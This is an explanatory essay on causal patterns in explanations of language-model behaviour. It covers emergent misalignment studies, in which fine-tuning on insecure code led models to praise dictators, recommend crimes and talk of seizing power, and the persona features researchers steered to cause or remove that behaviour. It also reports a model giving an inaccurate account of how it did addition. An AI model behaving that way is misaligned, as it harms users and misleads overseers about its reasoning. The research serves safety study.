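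A test of two much newer models suggests that such counts would need care. In *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon wrote short texts about either a chain of events or events with no causal connection. Two models from other companies then judged which events led to which. Of 38 texts, 27 passed the study's checks, but only 10 satisfied both judges. The chains were often ambiguous or out of order, and the judges often reported causal links between events that were supposed to be independent. The writers may have chosen events that did sound connected, so the failures can't all be attributed to the judges. A graph that one model extracts from another's explanation may therefore differ from the one the writer was told to follow.

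### Feedback and delays

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that models did poorly at recovering causal graphs from real documents, and that their performance was about the same whether or not the graph contained loops.

Language models can still get the details of a feedback loop wrong. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025), GPT-4o had to extract feedback loops from text and mark each link with a plus if the two quantities move in the same direction, or a minus if they move in opposite directions. Its errors included wrong signs in negative feedback loops of three, five and eight variables, and in a positive feedback loop. A loop is negative feedback only if it has an odd number of minuses, so one wrong sign makes a loop that steadies a system look like one that destabilises it.

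When tested on controlling a system with feedback, language models repeat a well-known human mistake. In the beer game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next one up, and deliveries take about two weeks. A shop that is four crates short might order four, then order four more a week later because the first order hasn't arrived. When both orders arrive, it has four crates too many. Repeated along the chain, this mistake can turn small changes in what customers buy into large swings in the factory's orders.

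Sterman showed in 1989 that human players cause these swings by not fully accounting for goods they have ordered but not yet received. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that language models make the same mistake when they place the orders, and that letting them negotiate can reduce the swings. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that models' orders can also vary from run to run, even when customer demand and the state of the supply chain are the same. Researchers therefore need many runs before they can attribute an oversized order to a failure to allow for the delay.

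## Causal patterns in explanations of AI model behaviour

Researchers who want to know why a language model gave a particular answer have an advantage over doctors and historians, because they can change one part of the model, leave the rest as it was and ask the same question again. Their explanations include a common cause, a chain, a common effect and something that looks like homeostasis, and such interventions can test each of them.

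A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers that each add something to them. Components called attention heads carry information from one word to another. Researchers often find that a certain combination of activations goes with a recognisable idea, such as Texas or sarcasm, and they call this combination a feature or a direction. They steer a model by adding more of a direction while the model runs, and they ablate a direction or a component by removing it.

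### One cause for many kinds of misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

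A popular explanation is that the training strengthens something like a character, or persona, that the model had already learned from human writing. The sort of person who slips flaws into someone's code might also give cruel advice, so one change inside the model would produce many kinds of bad behaviour, which makes this a common-cause explanation. The rival explanation is that training on a narrow task shifts many behaviours separately, because the same parts of the model happen to serve all of them.

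The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone resets the persona and changes nothing else. Suppose a fine-tuned model recommends crimes in 30% of its answers to one set of questions and talks about seizing power in 20% of its answers to another. If one feature causes both, resetting it should bring both figures close to zero. If they fall to 2% and 18%, the feature causes only the first. An overall misalignment score would hide this difference, because it would only show a drop from 25% to 10%. Many of the experiments report only an overall score.

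Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had increased the most and steered the model with each. Ten had strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

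When Wang and colleagues measured different kinds of misbehaviour separately, the results fit a single common cause less well. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No fine-tuned model had the same mixture of misbehaviour as any single feature produced.

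A causal graph of these results would have several persona features, each causing some of the behaviours, and most behaviours would have more than one cause. The graph would contain common causes, but no single cause of all the behaviours.

Later work on other models supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports steering four smaller models with publicly available weights. Adding one feature to Google's Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. In Gemma 2, though, three strong features each produced a different kind of misaligned answer to the same question. One led to declarations that everyone should worship the speaker, another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and the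 third to rallying speeches.

The features best at producing misalignment were not always good at removing it from fine-tuned models. This makes sense if misalignment has several possible causes, because a feature may be able to make a model misbehave without being what fine-tuning changed. Similarly, in the Zorg experiments, a disease could be enough to cause a symptom even in an alien whose symptom came from something else.

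### Do different models share the same cause?

A single persona might still explain emergent misalignment if the same internal change occurred whatever the training data. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this. They calculated a direction by subtracting a model's average activations during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Removing this direction made several differently trained models behave better. Directions extracted from different models were very similar, mostly scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

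Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this similarity depends on the training data. In the open model Olmo, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction cut it to 1.30%.

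The table shows this result alongside two other attempts to remove a shared cause. The experiments used different questions and judges, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Intervention | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Remove the model's own direction | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Li and colleagues | Remove the insecure-code model's direction | 4.48% | 15.28% |
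| Nadaf | Block persona directions during training | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Reset five attention heads, medical model | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Reset five attention heads, finance model | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Reset five attention heads, sports model | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Before any harmful training, Nadaf had a model read the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave him a small set of persona directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

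Blocking the persona directions prevented the broader misbehaviour, but it also stopped the model from learning to give bad medical advice, the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. This could be because the persona causes both behaviours, or because the blocking simply prevented the training from working. A model that still learned to give bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise would rule out the second explanation, though it would also show that the narrow behaviour doesn't depend on the persona.

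In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports recommendations. In each copy, they identified the five attention heads that pushed the activations most towards misalignment. Three of the five were the same in every copy. Resetting all five to their original behaviour removed about 41% of the misalignment in the medical model and roughly three quarters in the other two. Resetting random heads in the same layers had much less effect or none.

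They also transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one model to another. On a measure of how strongly a model favoured misaligned answers, the transplants restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The heads therefore have similar effects in all three models. However, all three models came from the same original, received training in a similar advice-giving format and answered only nine test questions. Li and colleagues also found similar directions under these conditions, so the result doesn't contradict theirs.

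### A rival based on similarity

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model misbehaves most on questions that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance for 822 questions using the original model's activations, before any harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, misbehaviour after training fell steadily as questions got further from the training data (average correlation −0.73). The original models showed almost no such relationship (−0.07).

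These figures make the prediction look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model. The distance would be a weaker predictor for any single question. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. They describe the misalignment as broad but uneven.

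Uneven misbehaviour could still have a common cause. A question about health might activate a reckless-adviser persona more strongly than a question about geometry, and a model trained on bad medical advice would then misbehave more on the health question. The two accounts make different predictions about questions that activate the persona equally. If the persona is the only route from training to misbehaviour, it should screen off distance, meaning that the model misbehaves equally on these questions however far they are from the training data. If distance still predicts misbehaviour among them, the persona can't be the whole explanation.

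In another test, Li and colleagues told the original models to act evil and found that distance no longer predicted misbehaviour reliably. Across four models, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. But the models differed widely. With the evil instruction, the correlation in Olmo was about as strong (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while in Gemma it was strongly positive (0.69). An instruction to be evil may also produce a different persona from the one that fine-tuning strengthens.

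Whether training causes misalignment depends on the format of the data as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, and misalignment dropped by 52.5% on average. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

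It is still uncertain how stable the phenomenon is. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore good behaviour in their insecure-code model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues' data may not have had this flaw, but the finding shows that the effect of a superficial property of the examples can easily be mistaken for a change of character.

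Su and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, make the broadest common-cause claim. They argue that one mechanism, the acquisition and activation of a character, explains emergent misalignment, hidden triggers planted during training and prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. They acknowledge that their measurements of character inside the models are correlational. The steering and removal experiments are therefore better evidence, and they favour a handful of personas with overlapping effects. A single evil persona is a simpler explanation, and readers who like one-cause explanations as much as most participants did on Zorg may accept it too quickly.

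### A chain from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, the word "capital" and Austin that didn't involve Texas.

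The researchers drew a graph of the active features and how strongly each influenced the others. Features for Texas appeared between those for Dallas and those for Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, leaving "Dallas" in the sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, this replacement would not have changed its answer.

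Lindsey and colleagues also found a weaker route from Dallas straight to Austin, so the graph isn't a pure chain, and the two-step account and the direct association are both partly right. The Texas features therefore don't completely screen off Dallas from the answer. Producing "Austin" also requires features for "capital", which join the route at the same point as the Texas features. Austin is therefore a common effect of Texas and "capital".

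People would still naturally describe this as a chain, like Keil and Wilson's account of the First World War, because the interesting part is how the model got from a city to its state. The chain is accurate as a partial description of the graph.

### Addition by two routes

The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another, in parallel, worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The model then combined the two results to get 95. Schoolchildren instead learn a chain of steps, in which they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9.

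Suppose the rough route narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, and the last-digit route shows that it ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the first route only needs to give a rough estimate.

This is a conjunctive common effect, because the model needs both routes to get the right answer. In this pattern, each route's failure should cause a different kind of mistake. Without the last-digit route, the model should give an answer of about the right size with the wrong final digit, such as 93. Without the rough route, the answer should end in 5 but could be far too large or small. In a chain of schoolbook steps, an error in the first step would also affect the second. If 6 and 9 came to 5 instead of 15, there would be nothing to carry and the answer would be 85.

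When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described a chain of steps that included carrying the 1. The answer was actually a common effect, produced jointly by multiple causes.

The most likely reason is that the model learned to describe addition from text in which people explain the schoolbook method. It learned to do addition separately, by getting better at predicting answers, and nothing in that training would make the two match. The description also came after the answer, so it can't have helped cause it. If the model had written out the carrying first, those steps would have been part of the text it was working from, and changing the carried digit might have changed the answer.

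When a chatbot explains its own behaviour as a clear chain of steps, it may only be following the way people usually explain such things. A model that is good at the causal problems in the previous section may still describe its own workings incorrectly.

These two cases are also selected examples, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also relies on a substitute model that imitates the original imperfectly. Chains and common effects may be easier to find with this method than other patterns, so we can't tell from the published cases how common each pattern is inside language models.

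### Self-repair and how it misleads

Removing a component from a model sometimes does less damage than expected because other components appear to make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a language model and found that another layer compensated. Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a model, which would encourage backups to develop, but the effect also appeared in models trained without these methods.

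Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several families of models and with ordinary text. The rest of the model usually recovered only part of what the missing head had contributed, though the amount varied between prompts and the model sometimes overcorrected.

At least two mechanisms could explain why a model's behaviour survives when one of its parts fails. Only one of them involves another part responding to the failure, as homeostasis requires.

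Suppose component A adds 6 points to the score of the correct answer and the rest of the model adds 2. In one version of the model, another component, B, is a counterweight that subtracts half of what A adds. In the other, B is a backup that adds nothing until A is completely off, then adds 3 points. The table shows what happens as a researcher turns A down.

| | A at full strength | A at half strength | A removed |
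|---|---|---|---|
| A's own contribution | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Counterweight's contribution | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total score with the counterweight | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Backup's contribution | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total score with the backup | 8 | 5 | 5 |

In both versions, removing A lowers the score by only 3 points, although A was contributing 6, because the third component's contribution rises by 3. A researcher who compares only the intact model with one that lacks A will underestimate A's contribution by half and can't tell which mechanism is responsible. The half-strength column distinguishes the mechanisms, because at half strength the counterweight's contribution has already changed and the backup's hasn't.

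The 3-point drop correctly measures how much worse the model does without A, but it is misleading as a measure of what A does in the working model. The backup version resembles the stories in which either of two causes is enough. The outcome barely depends on A, even though A produces it when present.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran a test like the one in the table. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They changed this signal gradually, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite verdict, instead of just removing it. They then measured how other parts of the model responded.

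The responses changed almost linearly with the signal's strength. Of 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 reliably changed with it. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the verdict less as the signal weakened, and 16 passed the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each response at three signal strengths and used it to predict the response at two strengths in between, with a typical error of about 9% of the response's full range. A straight line would have fitted much worse if the response came from a backup that stayed inactive until the signal was nearly gone.

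They conclude that self-repair is the release of an existing opposition. They make a good case for this task, but it is a single task with a one-word answer. They also chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. A different mechanism may explain the other three.

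Neither mechanism regulates anything the way a thermostat does. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which needs a loop. While a language model computes its next word, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later component can't restore the missing one. The counterweight halves the effect of any change in A, but it responds to A directly, which makes it more like feedforward control.

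A regulator should also respond to a change in the output whatever caused it. A researcher could test this by lowering the score of the correct answer without changing A. A component that regulates the answer would respond, while one that only offsets A would not. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same directions responded when they disturbed the models in a second, unrelated way, but this is consistent with both accounts if the second disturbance also weakened the original signal.

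Loops can arise over longer stretches of text, because each word a model generates becomes part of its input for the next. A model that detects and corrects a mistake in its written working comes closer to regulation than anything in these experiments. Self-repair isn't homeostasis in Boyd's sense, because the components don't keep one another in existence.

Self-repair also complicates the search for a common cause. When Haseeb and Tahir reset five attention heads in their medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained. Other components may have been causing the rest from the start, or later components may have compensated for part of the change. Resetting the heads gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did with neurons, could help distinguish these possibilities.

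### What people want from an explanation of an AI system

A full causal graph of a model's behaviour would be too large for anyone to follow, and researchers may not be able to produce one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team used to aim for a complete understanding of models but now focuses on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

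One of Anthropic's new priorities is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including incidents that affected real people and systems. Lindsey notes a growing need to explain these causes clearly to the public. Investigators therefore have to choose which causes to mention and how to arrange them, much as the doctor does with the tired patient.

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and argued that AI researchers had relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, select a few causes from many, and explain things to one another as part of a conversation. Most of this evidence came from explanations of everyday events and human behaviour, so it gave researchers reason to expect the same of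 explanations of AI but did not test whether this was true.

His point about contrasts applies well to the model that answered "Austin". The useful cause is Texas if someone asks why it didn't answer "Sacramento", and the word "capital" if they ask why it didn't answer "Houston". Texas and "capital" converge in the same graph, so each answer leaves out half of it. Similarly, someone who asks why a fine-tuned model praises dictators when the original didn't will want to hear about the flawed code it was trained on. Someone comparing it with a model trained on the same code, but where the code was for a security course, will want to hear that the first model's code came without a good reason for its flaws.

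Experiments with users have also varied the number of causes in an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Only some participants could see how the model combined these facts. People were best at predicting the model's estimates when it used two facts and they could see how it worked. But seeing how the model worked made people worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

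In all of these versions, several facts converged on one price, so the experiment concerns the size of a common-effect explanation, not the choice between patterns. An experimenter could study that choice by giving three groups different explanations of emergent misalignment. One group would read that fine-tuning strengthened one persona, which caused illegal advice, talk of power and factual errors. A second would read that it strengthened several personas with overlapping effects, and a third that each kind of misbehaviour led to the next. The explanations would need to be equally long and detailed, and mention the same three kinds of misbehaviour.

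The experimenter could then ask people which account they found most satisfying and what they expected to happen if engineers removed the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues' steering results suggest that illegal recommendations would become rarer but that factual errors might well continue. People who had read about a single persona would probably expect everything to improve. If they also preferred that account, the explanation they found most satisfying would have made them too confident in the repair.
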